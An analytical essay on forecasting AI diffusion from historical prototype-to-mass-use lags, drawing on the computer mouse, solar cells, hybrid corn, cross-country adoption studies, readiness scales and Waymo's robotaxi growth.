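# Using the lag from lab prototype to mass deployment to forecast AI diffusion

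## What is the lag from prototype to mass use, and how could it serve as a forecast?

The lag from prototype to mass use is the number of years between a technology's first working laboratory version and its use by a stated large share of the people or firms that could use it. Economists and historians measure this lag for technologies that have already spread, a process economists call diffusion. Some forecasters add the lag of past technologies to the date of a recent prototype to get a rough year for mass use. They hope to use this method to estimate when artificial intelligence that works in a research lab today will be part of ordinary work and life.

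The computer mouse is a simple first example. Douglas Engelbart was studying how people and computers could work together at the Stanford Research Institute in California, and the chief engineer, Bill English, built the first mouse for that project. SRI International's *The computer mouse and interactive computing* and the Computer History Museum's catalogue record *Prototype Engelbart Mouse* both date it to 1964. Engelbart demonstrated it publicly in 1968. Apple's Macintosh, the first successful computer built around a mouse, came out in 1984, but most of the industry stayed with text-based DOS until Microsoft produced usable versions of Windows in the early 1990s. Windows 95, released in 1995, completed the industry's shift to mouse-based computing.

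When Engelbart died in 2013, Timothy B. Lee of The Washington Post told this story in an article that Drobnis (2013), in *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse*, quotes at length. Lee put the prototype in 1963, the year Engelbart first sketched the idea in a notebook. He also attached a general rule to the story, which survives in The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag*: about thirty years is typical for a breakthrough in computing to get "from the first laboratory prototype to commercial ubiquity". Then he applied it. The first car able to drive itself over long distances dated from 2005, so self-driving cars should go on sale sometime in the 2020s and become common in the 2030s. (Companies did begin selling driverless rides in the 2020s.)

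The rule is attractive because it needs only one date and one number. But both depend on what the forecaster decides to count.

### Which two dates?

A technology usually passes its milestones in the same order. Somebody obtains a research result, such as a physical effect or an algorithm, and somebody (often somebody else) builds a prototype that works in the lab. A company makes a first sale or, for software, a public release. Use stays low for a while and then starts to climb quickly, which is the takeoff. It becomes wide use when it passes a stated share of potential users, and at saturation it levels off. Any two of these milestones give a lag. For the mouse, the choice changes the answer by a factor of ten:

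| Counting from | Years to the Macintosh (1984) | Years to Windows 95 (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (1964) | 20 | 31 |
| Public demonstration (1968) | 16 | 27 |
| Xerox Star, a computer that came with a mouse (1981) | 3 | 14 |

Naked Capitalism's *The Mother of All Demos Presented by Douglas Engelbart 1968* (2013) counts 16 years from the demonstration to the Macintosh, about half of Lee's thirty for the mouse. Neither count is wrong, because the Macintosh is closer to a takeoff and Windows 95 is closer to wide use. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Creator of the Computer Mouse Never Received Any Royalties* says the mouse became the standard way to control a desktop computer in the late 1980s, between the two. None of these accounts gives the share of computer users who had a mouse, so all of them date mass use by a product launch or a general impression.

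Even the first sale is hard to date. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* puts it in 1981, when Xerox sold the first computer system that came with a mouse. But the German company Telefunken was already offering a mouse of its own design as an optional extra for its terminals in October 1968, two months before Engelbart's demonstration. If Telefunken's offer counts, a mouse was on the market four years after the prototype, and mass use took another 27 years.

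The measured lag for solar power also depends on which events mark its start and end. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measures from the first laboratory test of a prototype, which for solar is the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954. Counting from the late 1870s, when scientists established the underlying effect in selenium, would add about 75 years. Gross and colleagues count 37 years from invention to market introduction because they were timing commercial plants that feed the electricity grid. Bell was using a solar panel to power telephone lines in Georgia by 1955, one year after the invention.

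The lag also depends on how much use counts as "wide". Gross and colleagues chose 20% of a product's peak number in use, and said that there is no right answer. Other researchers they list chose 10% of eventual saturation, 25% of world energy supply, or anything from 5% to 50% of the market. The choice already matters for AI. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of American occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

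Calculating a share of peak use also requires knowing the peak, which nobody knows for a technology that is still growing. Gross and colleagues used the current number in use instead, which they acknowledge can make the lag look too short. Suppose a product has 100 million users today and will eventually peak at a billion. It reached 20% of today's figure when it had 20 million users, but it won't reach 20% of its peak until it has 200 million.

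Two other lags have similar names. The release lag is the time from when a lab first shows a capability internally to when it offers it to the general public, so it can end before most people have heard of the capability. Economists use "adoption lag" to mean the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, even if only a few people there use it.

### The shape of the spread

Between first sale and saturation, use tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic:

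share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is the date, and share(t) is the fraction of potential users who have the technology by then. K is the ceiling at which the share levels off. The midpoint, t0, is the date when the share reaches half of K and is growing fastest. The parameter r sets how fast use grows. Rising from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes about 4/r years, which is four years if r = 1 and eight if r = 0.5.

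*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers, using three numbers to describe each district: an origin, a slope and a ceiling. The slope and ceiling correspond to r and K, but the origin differs slightly from t0. The later *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) took the origin as the date when farmers in an area had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids.

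All three numbers varied widely. Breeders had the essential technique, the double cross, by 1918. Parts of Iowa reached the 10% mark in 1936, a lag of 18 years, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached it only after 1948, a lag of more than 30. Southern farmers got suitable seed later because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to where they expected the most profit. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% because the seed wasn't profitable on poor land.

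We can also use the formula to calculate how much the choice of threshold matters, because use reaches a given share s at the date t0 − ln(K/s − 1)/r. For example, a product might level off at 80% of potential users and pass its midpoint 20 years after first sale. If r is 0.2, it reaches 5% of potential users after about 6.5 years and 50% after about 22.5. If r is 0.5, it reaches those shares after about 14.5 and 21 years. With the slower curve, two people who agree on every fact could still date "mass use" 16 years apart because they chose different thresholds. If the ceiling is below the threshold, use never reaches it.

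The ceiling, K, is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from early figures. While use is still far below K, the curve is almost a pure exponential, and K and t0 affect only its starting height. At r = 0.2, a technology heading for 20% of users looks nearly the same in its first years as one heading for 80% with a midpoint seven years later. Griliches added that the ceiling can also move, for instance when breeders develop better hybrids.

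### How many users, and how much use

So far "use" has meant whether somebody uses a technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin. The intensive margin is how much adopters use it. The two can differ widely, as they do for generative AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in a US survey for the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. If the users work about as long as everyone else, AI assists roughly a sixth of their hours.

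If the threshold for wide use is 20% of workers, generative AI had already passed it by the third quarter of 2024, when 28.2% used it weekly, but if the threshold is 20% of work hours, wide use is still well in the future. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that adoption means use, not availability, and that even a free product anyone can open today won't be adopted until people change their habits and workflows.

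Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied two centuries of technology across countries and found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged, while intensity of use had diverged. They attribute the widening of income gaps during the twentieth century to that divergence in intensity. Even a correct forecast of when a technology arrives may therefore be a poor guide to when it changes an economy.

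### Adding a lag, or watching for signs

Lee's method uses a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The forecaster decides which earlier technologies the new one resembles, finds out how long they took to go from prototype to mass use, and assumes that the new one will take about as long.

The lag varies too much between technologies to plan around. Gross and colleagues found a median of 32 years from invention to wide use across 13 energy and consumer technologies, close to Lee's thirty, but individual cases ranged from 20 to 69 years. Counting from 2005, these lags would put wide use of self-driving cars between 2025 and 2074, with a median of 2037.

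Gross and colleagues also left out failed technologies, partly because good data exist mainly for successes. Generalising from successes alone is survivorship bias. A lag from such a sample is only an estimate of about how long a technology takes to spread if it spreads at all. To get the chance of wide use by a given year, a forecaster has to multiply the chance implied by those lags by the chance that the technology ever spreads. If only half of comparable prototypes ever reach wide use, the chance of wide use by the median year is a quarter, not a half.

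The blogger Kevin Drum had a different objection, which The Dish printed alongside Lee's forecast. He wrote that many of these inventions "depend on computing power", and that computers cheap and powerful enough for self-driving cars on a large scale were still about a decade away. If he was right, much of the thirty years was spent waiting for hardware to get cheaper, and a forecaster would do better to track the price of computing than to count years. There would be no obvious reason for a program that runs on phones people already own to take thirty years to reach mass use.

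To show that a typical lag is predictive and doesn't just fit the mouse, a forecaster would need to fix the start date, the threshold and the reference class before knowing the outcome, and include prototypes that never reached mass use. For technologies outside the original sample, the lag would also have to predict dates more accurately than a simple alternative, such as extending the current sales trend.

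The other approach is to look for signs that a particular technology is nearing mass use, instead of assuming a standard lag. These signs are called leading indicators: things we can measure now that tend to change before the outcome does. The usual candidates are new prototypes, patents, technical standards and pilots (limited trials in a real workplace or market before a decision to deploy widely). An indicator could be useful even if total lags vary from 20 to 69 years, provided it changes at a fairly steady interval before takeoff.

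To forecast from patents, we need to know how often they led to successful products, which means including the technologies that failed. Looking backward from a successful product can mislead us, because it will turn up a prototype and often a patent, but this shows only how often successes had patents. The indicator also has to add something to what early sales figures already reveal. Patents may also be a poor guide to timing. Engelbart's institute filed for its patent on the mouse in 1967 and received it in 1970, 25 years before Windows 95. Someone watching patents would have known that the mouse existed, but not how soon it would reach mass use.

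Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe a plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system. It would detect when agents cross the capability thresholds for large real-world effects in a given field. They call such thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact", and they present the project as a way to understand the present rather than predict the future. If they are right that the thresholds are necessary, a forecaster could rule out large effects for now in a field where agents haven't crossed one. Crossing it would remove that obstacle but wouldn't show when mass use will come.

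## How long did earlier computing technologies take, and is the lag shrinking?

Measured lags for computing technologies range from two years to about thirty, largely because researchers chose different start and end points. Studies that follow a technology from the laboratory to wide use in one market mostly find lags of 20 to 30 years. Economists who compare many countries find much shorter lags for recent technologies, but they measure the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it.

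### Software ideas: about 17 years

In 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published one of the first studies of how long new software methods took to become common practice, after an earlier paper by Riddle alone. The US Defense Department worried at the time that such methods were not reaching its projects fast enough. Redwine and Riddle examined case histories of compilers, structured programming, the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 programming language, several military software standards and other technologies.

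*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes six phases used to study how software technology matures. Researchers first explore a problem, then discuss possible solutions informally, then try out a first version. In the fourth phase the developers apply the technology to real problems, and in the fifth outsiders do too. The sixth phase is popularization, with milestones when the technology reaches 40% and 70% of its user community.

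Going from basic research to popularization took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23 years. *Making change* (Pfleeger, 1998) describes the end point as the time when an idea could be "popularized and disseminated to the technical community at large", so the 17 years exclude the further spread to 40% or 70% of users. They also include basic research done before anybody had a working version. The average time from a developed technology to wide availability was only 7.5 years. A forecaster who already has a working prototype should start from something closer to 7.5 years, then add the time needed to reach mass use.

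Many of the cases were also unfinished. By 1985, only six of the 14 technologies that Redwine and Riddle placed on their scale had reached popularization. Knowledge-based systems, an early form of AI, were still used mainly by their own developers, and two other technologies hadn't got past first trials. If the 17-year average covers only the finished cases, it is too short because it leaves out the slowest technologies.

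Redwine and Riddle didn't offer their average as a forecasting rule. Locklear reports that they thought they had too few cases to say what a normal lag was, and that they considered it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

Locklear re-examined the study mainly by searching for papers that cite it and recording whether each one agreed with it, relied on it or preferred a different model. This shows how other researchers regarded the study, but doesn't test its dates. Some of the citing papers add new cases, though. One traces how robotic systems matured over 20 years. Another, by Scaffidi, follows the spreadsheet. Software Arts created the first spreadsheet for customers in 1979, and in 1989, even among Americans who already used a computer at work, only 10% used a spreadsheet.

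### From the laboratory to wide use: 20 to 30 years

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have charted the path from computing research to industry since 1995. The chart is nicknamed "tire tracks" because it shows university research, company research and products as parallel coloured tracks, with arrows where ideas or people moved between them. The newest version, in *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), runs from early research to a successful product or a large industry.

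The Academies conclude that the time varies widely, can run to decades, and is hard to predict in advance, but they don't calculate an average lag. We can't use the chart to estimate how common long lags are, because a committee picked the arrows as good examples of research that paid off. The documentation behind the arrows was not preserved for the reports before 2012.

The computer scientists Bill Buxton and Butler Lampson estimated this incubation period at about twenty years. That is close to Redwine and Riddle's average for software, and shorter than the thirty-year rule that Timothy B. Lee based on the computer mouse.

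For a firmer end point we can go back to Gross and colleagues, who counted from the first laboratory version to 20% of peak use. Their median of 32 years mixes consumer goods with power stations. The oldest piece of consumer electronics in their sample, the cathode-ray television, took 44 years from 1912. Four later electronic products were faster:

| Technology | Market | Laboratory version | Market introduction | 20% of peak use | Total years |
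|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen (LCD) televisions | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machines and cards | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| Video recorders | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Mobile phones | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |

These four totals are fairly close, but the split between development and time on the market varies. Video recorders took 19 years to develop and only eight more to reach wide use, while LCD televisions went on sale after five years and took another 15. Each product reached wide use 8 to 16 years after it went on sale.

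The nine consumer and energy-using products in the sample took a median of 27 years, against 43 for the four ways of generating electricity. Products that replaced an existing one also took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for products that had to create a new market. These groups are small, and Gross and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from them. The 24 years recorded for LED lights, one of the nine products, can only be a minimum because their deployment wasn't complete. They made up just 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

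People who already own a technology can upgrade faster than newcomers adopt it. Shane Greenstein found that average practice in mainframe computing trailed best practice by at most six to seven years. For AI, this lag may be a better guide to how quickly existing users move to a new model than to how quickly people start using AI.

### How economists date a technology's arrival

All of these samples are small. The cross-country studies have hundreds of estimates, but these measure the adoption lag, which ends when a technology arrives in a country.

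Good records of the first computer or telephone in each country rarely exist. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, got around this by inferring the arrival date from later figures on how much of the technology each country had. They published the study in a journal in 2010. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, their equation has this form:

log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

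In this equation, t is the date, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so the technology arrives in the year τ + D. The constant a differs between countries and moves the whole curve up or down, and b is a steady trend. The last term makes it possible to estimate when the technology arrived, because it climbs steeply just after arrival and then flattens out. One year after arrival, it grows ten times as fast as it does ten years after. If two countries are otherwise alike but growth is slowing more quickly in one of them, that country must have got the technology more recently.

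Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that both were the same everywhere. For steam and motor ships, they measured the lag from 1788, the year of the first American patent on a steamboat design. The fitted curves date the ships' arrival to 1813 in the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 in Argentina (80 years), 1901 in Japan (113 years) and 1959 in Nigeria (171 years).

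When Comin and Hobijn tested the method on simulated data that followed their model, it recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. Data from real countries are messier. The curve fits Japanese shipping badly, for instance, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole merchant fleet. In other countries, the records begin long after the technology arrived, so they miss the informative early part of the curve. Comin and Hobijn discarded any estimate that was too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, which left 836 of 1,278 estimates.

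A study of 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 found an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. Comin and Mestieri later studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years.

The newest estimates come from a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the list to 31 technologies by adding mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars. Its average is 41 years. The three averages are close, but they don't independently confirm each other, because all three teams drew most of their data from the same historical database.

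An average of 41 years is also of little use for forecasting anything in particular, because it combines cotton spindles (117 years) with 4G networks (2 years). These are WIPO's averages for computing and communications:

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Countries | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | First computer based on a microprocessor, 1973 | 63 | 14 |
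| Cellphones | First call from a portable cellphone, 1973 | 71 | 14 |
| Internet | Introduction of its basic protocol, TCP/IP, 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 23 | 8 |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 43 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 32 | 2 |

Cellphones took about 26 years to go from the first call to wide use in the United States, much longer than the 14 years from prototype to mass use that a reader could easily take from this table. Comin and Hobijn estimated that cellphones arrived in the United States five years sooner than the world average of 15 years in their data. That puts their arrival in about 1983, ten years after the first call and the same year that Gross and colleagues give for mobile phones going on sale there. Gross and colleagues date wide use in the United States to 1999, 16 years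 later.

The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G measure use even less directly, because they come from counts of people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

### Has the lag been shrinking?

Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began well before the digital era and didn't noticeably speed up with it.

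A linear trend like this can't continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledged. Personal computers had a lag of 14 years from 1973. If the lag falls by 4.3 years per decade from there, it reaches zero for anything invented after about 2006. The later papers avoid this problem by fitting the logarithm of the lag, so that the lag shrinks by a constant percentage and never reaches zero.

On that basis, Fink and colleagues found that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which halves it in 62 years. Much of the fall comes from poorer countries catching up. The rate is 1.2% a year in developing economies but only 0.7% in advanced economies, where the lag takes about a century to halve. Comin and Hobijn's regional figures show the same pattern. The telegraph reached the sub-Saharan countries in their data about 30 years later than the average country, while the internet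 reached them only about one year later. Forecasts of AI use in the United States or Europe should therefore assume that the lag is shrinking more slowly than the world average suggests.

The year of invention also leaves much of the variation in lags unexplained. In WIPO's data, kidney transplants and solar cells both start in 1954, but their average lags were 14 and 56 years. Electric cars, personal computers and cellphones all start in 1973, but electric cars had a lag of 37 years, compared with 14 for the other two. In Comin and Hobijn's analysis, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%. A forecaster's choice of past technologies for comparison therefore matters more than whether they adjust for a general speed-up.

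The most quotable evidence that the lag is shrinking is in the abstract of the WIPO paper, which gives a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's results. Only two of its technologies, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000, and their lags of 7 and 2 years average about 5 when weighted by the number of countries. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 average 16.5 years, so the 15-year figure appears to be for technologies invented after 1950, mislabeled as after 2000.

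### Two forecasts for a technology invented in 2022

Fink and colleagues also fitted separate equations to technologies invented before and after 1990. Both have the form

ln(lag) = A − B × (year of invention − 1820)

We can use them to forecast the adoption lag of a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is 202 years after 1820.

For the world, the pre-1990 equation has A = 4.255 and B = 0.00923. The logarithm of the lag is 4.255 − 1.864 = 2.391, so the lag is about 11 years. The post-1990 equation has A = 11.96 and B = 0.0570. The logarithm is 11.96 − 11.514 = 0.446, so the lag is about 1.6 years.

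The average country gets the technology in 2033 according to one equation and in late 2023 according to another from the same paper. Each equation fits its own data reasonably well.

Neither equation predicts well outside its own period. The pre-1990 equation would have predicted lags of 12 to 15 years for the three mobile networks, but the estimated lags are 8, 7 and 2 years. The post-1990 equation is badly wrong even for the digital technologies that came just before its starting date. It gives about 14 years for the internet, invented in 1983, and more than 25 for personal computers, invented in 1973, but the estimated lags are 6 and 14 years.

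The main weakness of the 1.6-year forecast is that it rests on only three technologies, all successive generations of mobile networks. The regression uses 90 country estimates, but they share just three invention dates (1991, 2001 and 2009). The data therefore can't show whether the lag fell because technology in general was spreading faster or because each new mobile network was an upgrade to the one before. The equation for advanced economies, which gives a lag of just under one year for 2022, is based on only 12 observations, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

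There is a further problem with how the method dates these arrivals. The logarithm in the diffusion equation doesn't exist for zero or negative numbers, so the fitted curve can't put a technology's arrival later than the first year of a country's data. If the records begin soon after launch, the estimated lag has to be short. WIPO took its coverage figures from the International Telecommunication Union, and the series for each network began sooner after launch than the one before:

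| Network | Launch | First year of coverage data | Gap (years) | Median estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |

The median lags are almost identical to the gaps. If we drop all the country estimates and fit the same kind of line to the three gaps alone, it falls by 6.0% a year, compared with 5.7% for the post-1990 equation. The apparent acceleration may largely reflect how promptly statisticians began counting each new network.

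Electric cars show the same pattern. Their lag is measured from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and the average of 37 years puts their arrival in 2010, the year the data begin. The standard deviation across 21 countries is only one year, and it's hard to believe that electric cars really reached all of them at almost the same time.

Fink and colleagues also kept only 98 of the 251 mobile network estimates and had to discard the rest as implausible or imprecise. The post-1990 regression leaves out eight more, presumably because their lags were zero or negative and so have no logarithm.

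So I would put little weight on 1.6 years and treat 11 years as a continuation of the older trend, which recent digital technologies have tended to outpace.

ChatGPT fit neither forecast. Fink and colleagues report that the United States supplied more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI at launch, but only about 25% within a month. A product that anybody with a browser can open reaches most countries within weeks of release. The adoption lag, in the economists' sense, has almost vanished for such a product, and forecasting it is of very little use for predicting when most people will use the product or how much.

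### Missing failures and unfinished cases

Gross and colleagues left out failures, and so did other researchers. The National Academies charted research that had led to products, and the cross-country studies covered major technologies that had spread through both rich and poor countries.

This survivorship bias can make the lag appear to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose that in every period a third of successful technologies take 10 years to spread, a third take 30 and a third take 50. By 2023, all the successful technologies invented in 1960 have spread, with an average lag of 30 years. Only the fastest third of those invented in 2000 have spread, with an average lag of 10 years. A researcher comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that the lag had fallen by two-thirds.

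The real data have this problem. No technology invented in 2009 could show a 40-year lag by 2023, however slowly it spreads. A slow technology from the 1990s or 2000s isn't on the list yet. To measure the trend fairly, a researcher would have to list prototypes from each period without knowing which succeeded, then compare the share that had spread after the same number of years, say 15.

Gross and colleagues found that the more recent products in their sample had generally spread faster too, but noted that their definition pushes the results in this direction. For products that are still growing, it uses the current number in use as the peak, which shortens their lag. LCD televisions took 20 years and cathode-ray televisions 44, and some of that difference may come from the definition.

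### When does the clock start?

The lags in these studies start from different kinds of events. For steamships, Comin and Hobijn used a patent; for cars, a working vehicle; for cellphones, a first phone call; and for electricity, the opening of a commercial power station. A lag that starts with a commercial launch leaves out the years of development, so it will be shorter than one that starts with a prototype, even if the two technologies spread at the same speed.

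The claim that mobile technology has been spreading ever faster depends heavily on the choice of start date. WIPO counts the lag for cellphones from the first call in 1973, but it counts the lags for 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches. If we count from the American launch of cellphones in 1983 instead, their average lag drops from 14 years to about 4. The average lags for cellphones, 2G, 3G and 4G are then 4, 8, 7 and 2 years, which is no longer a steady decline.

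The internet's short lag depends on a similar choice. The lag is 6 years if counted from the introduction of TCP/IP in 1983, but 20 years if counted from 1969, when the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, was already running. Even the choice between two plausible laboratory dates can matter. Comin and Mestieri dated synthetic fibres to 1931 and got an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues dated them to 1924 and got 37.

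Some technologies have more than one reasonable starting date because researchers dropped them and later returned to them, a pattern the National Academies call resurgence. Companies worked on virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academic researchers reinvented the idea in the 1990s, and it became a foundation of cloud computing. Early work on neural networks also stalled, and researchers later revived it as deep learning once they had better algorithms, more data and far more computing power. Measuring the lag from the first neural network instead of from the revival makes it several decades longer.

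In hindsight, it's easy to pick a prototype that gives a neat lag of thirty years, or ten. A forecaster has to decide which of several rough early versions of a new technology counts as the prototype, without knowing whether a better one will replace it.

### Arriving sooner, but not used as much

Comin and Mestieri found a large divergence between Western and non-Western countries in how intensively they used technologies. They inferred intensity from the height of the diffusion curve, after adjusting for income and date of arrival. Non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and this relative intensity fell by 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented.

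Fink and colleagues found a similar but smaller fall, of 0.3% a year, for inventions from before 1990. Among the digital technologies in this group, developing economies used personal computers about half as intensively as advanced economies, and the internet and cellphones about 43% to 44% as intensively. The internet had this gap even though it took an average of only six years to arrive.

The three mobile networks are the exception. Developing economies reach 110% of the advanced economies' intensity for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Fink and colleagues interpret this as leapfrogging, with countries going straight to mobile networks instead of building out landlines first. But these figures again measure how many people are within range of a signal, so someone who lives near a 4G mast but can't afford a phone counts as much as someone who streams video all day.

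## How much does a working prototype tell about the date of mass use?

A working prototype shows that a technology is possible, but gives little idea of when most people will use it. Stanford University's self-driving car crossed a desert in 2005, but the general public couldn't hail a driverless car until 15 years later. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT, which uses a later model from the same series, only two and a half years later. Engineers have a standard scale for rating a technology's maturity, so we can ask whether a rating would have helped distinguish these cases.

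### Rating how ready a technology is

The technology readiness scale, which NASA developed for space hardware, has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed only a basic principle. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in real operation. Organisations that fund or buy technology use the scale to compare the maturity of very different projects. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), from a partnership between NASA and two US defence and intelligence bodies, lists scales derived from it for algorithms, manufacturing and commercialization. It also warns that autonomous systems are hard to rate because their capabilities are changing quickly.

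Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, adapted the scale to machine learning. They thought modern tools had made machine learning systems easy to deploy and that teams were rushing, whereas spacecraft engineers test everything in stages. Lavin and a larger group set out a fuller version in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). It runs from level 0, where the work is mostly reading and mathematics and may not involve data, to deployment at level 9. A team can send a project back to an earlier level when it finds a problem, so a project at level 7 isn't necessarily two steps from the end.

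Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, working for the European Commission's AI Watch project, added that readiness depends on how general the task is. They rated each kind of AI at several degrees of generality, and narrow versions tended to score higher than general ones. A single rating for "self-driving cars" would therefore mean very little. Stanford's car was perhaps at level 6 for crossing a desert on a closed course, but far lower for driving through a city full of pedestrians.

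The problem persists after a product is on sale. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has run a driverless service in Phoenix for years, which is level 9 by any interpretation. Yet Waymo doesn't expect to carry its first riders in Toronto until 2028. Hybrid corn also spread one locality at a time.

None of these schemes attaches a number of years to a readiness level, and their designers didn't test whether technologies at level 7 reach the market sooner than those at level 5. *RAIL* (2026) describes a program that assigns AI readiness levels automatically. That could make rating less work, but a forecaster would still need to know how long technologies usually stay at each level.

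The solar cell shows how long wide use can lag behind readiness. Within a year of its invention, it was arguably near readiness level 9 for powering remote telephone lines, but it was still decades away from competing with coal plants.

A technology can also be ready before its users are. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes rating human readiness alongside technical readiness in the military, while acknowledging that such ratings can be subjective. The human readiness rating would cover whether operators know a system's limits and how it fails, and whether commanders trust it enough to use it.

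### From a desert race to robotaxis

Lee dated the self-driving prototype to 2005. That October, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Five of the 23 entrants finished, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. No vehicle had completed eight miles in the previous race, in 2004.

He could reasonably have chosen an earlier prototype. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. A 30-year lag from 1995 would have put self-driving cars everywhere by 2025, which didn't happen.

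Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, joked that "since the 1930s, self-driving cars have been just 20 years away" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2012). Companies then became far more optimistic, and *Self-Driving Cars* (Strether, 2016) collected some of their forecasts. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, almost regarded self-driving as "a solved problem" and expected to get there in a few years. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving fleets to spread quickly and provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, by 2021.

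By 2021 there was only a small driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs, which Waymo had opened to the public in October 2020. Tesla's first autonomous rides came in 2025 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of territory in about a week, an area about the size of Tesla's entire service area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

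Waymo's own growth was slow and then very fast. Its paid rides rose tenfold in 22 months, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to figures that Oh compiled for Sherwood News. In October 2026, Stumpf still put the average at more than half a million, even though Waymo had expanded from about ten US cities to 15 since March.

The best public data come from California, where companies have to report to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Most of that growth came before the summer. September was only 8% above April's peak, and the third quarter was 3% below the second. This may be partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them gradually.

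Each new city also takes time. In Dallas, Waymo opened its service to people from an interest list in February and to everybody in August, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders (Waymo, 2026).

### How the forecasts turned out

Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to one million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, still described that path two months later in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The same month, Waymo (2026) announced $16 billion of new investment and plans for more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo.

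| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy B. Lee | 2013 | On sale in the 2020s | Correct |
| Timothy B. Lee | 2013 | Common in the 2030s | Still open |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides within five years | Wrong |
| Waymo | 2025 | One million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Somewhat over half a million |
| Waymo | 2026 | More than 20 additional cities in 2026 | Nine more in the US, with London and Tokyo still in testing |

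Waymo would need a sudden jump to reach a million paid rides a week. It had about 4,000 cars in October, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, which works out to roughly 125 paid rides per car per week. At that rate, a million rides would take 8,000 cars. Waymo wanted that many by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026), so it had about ten weeks to double its fleet.

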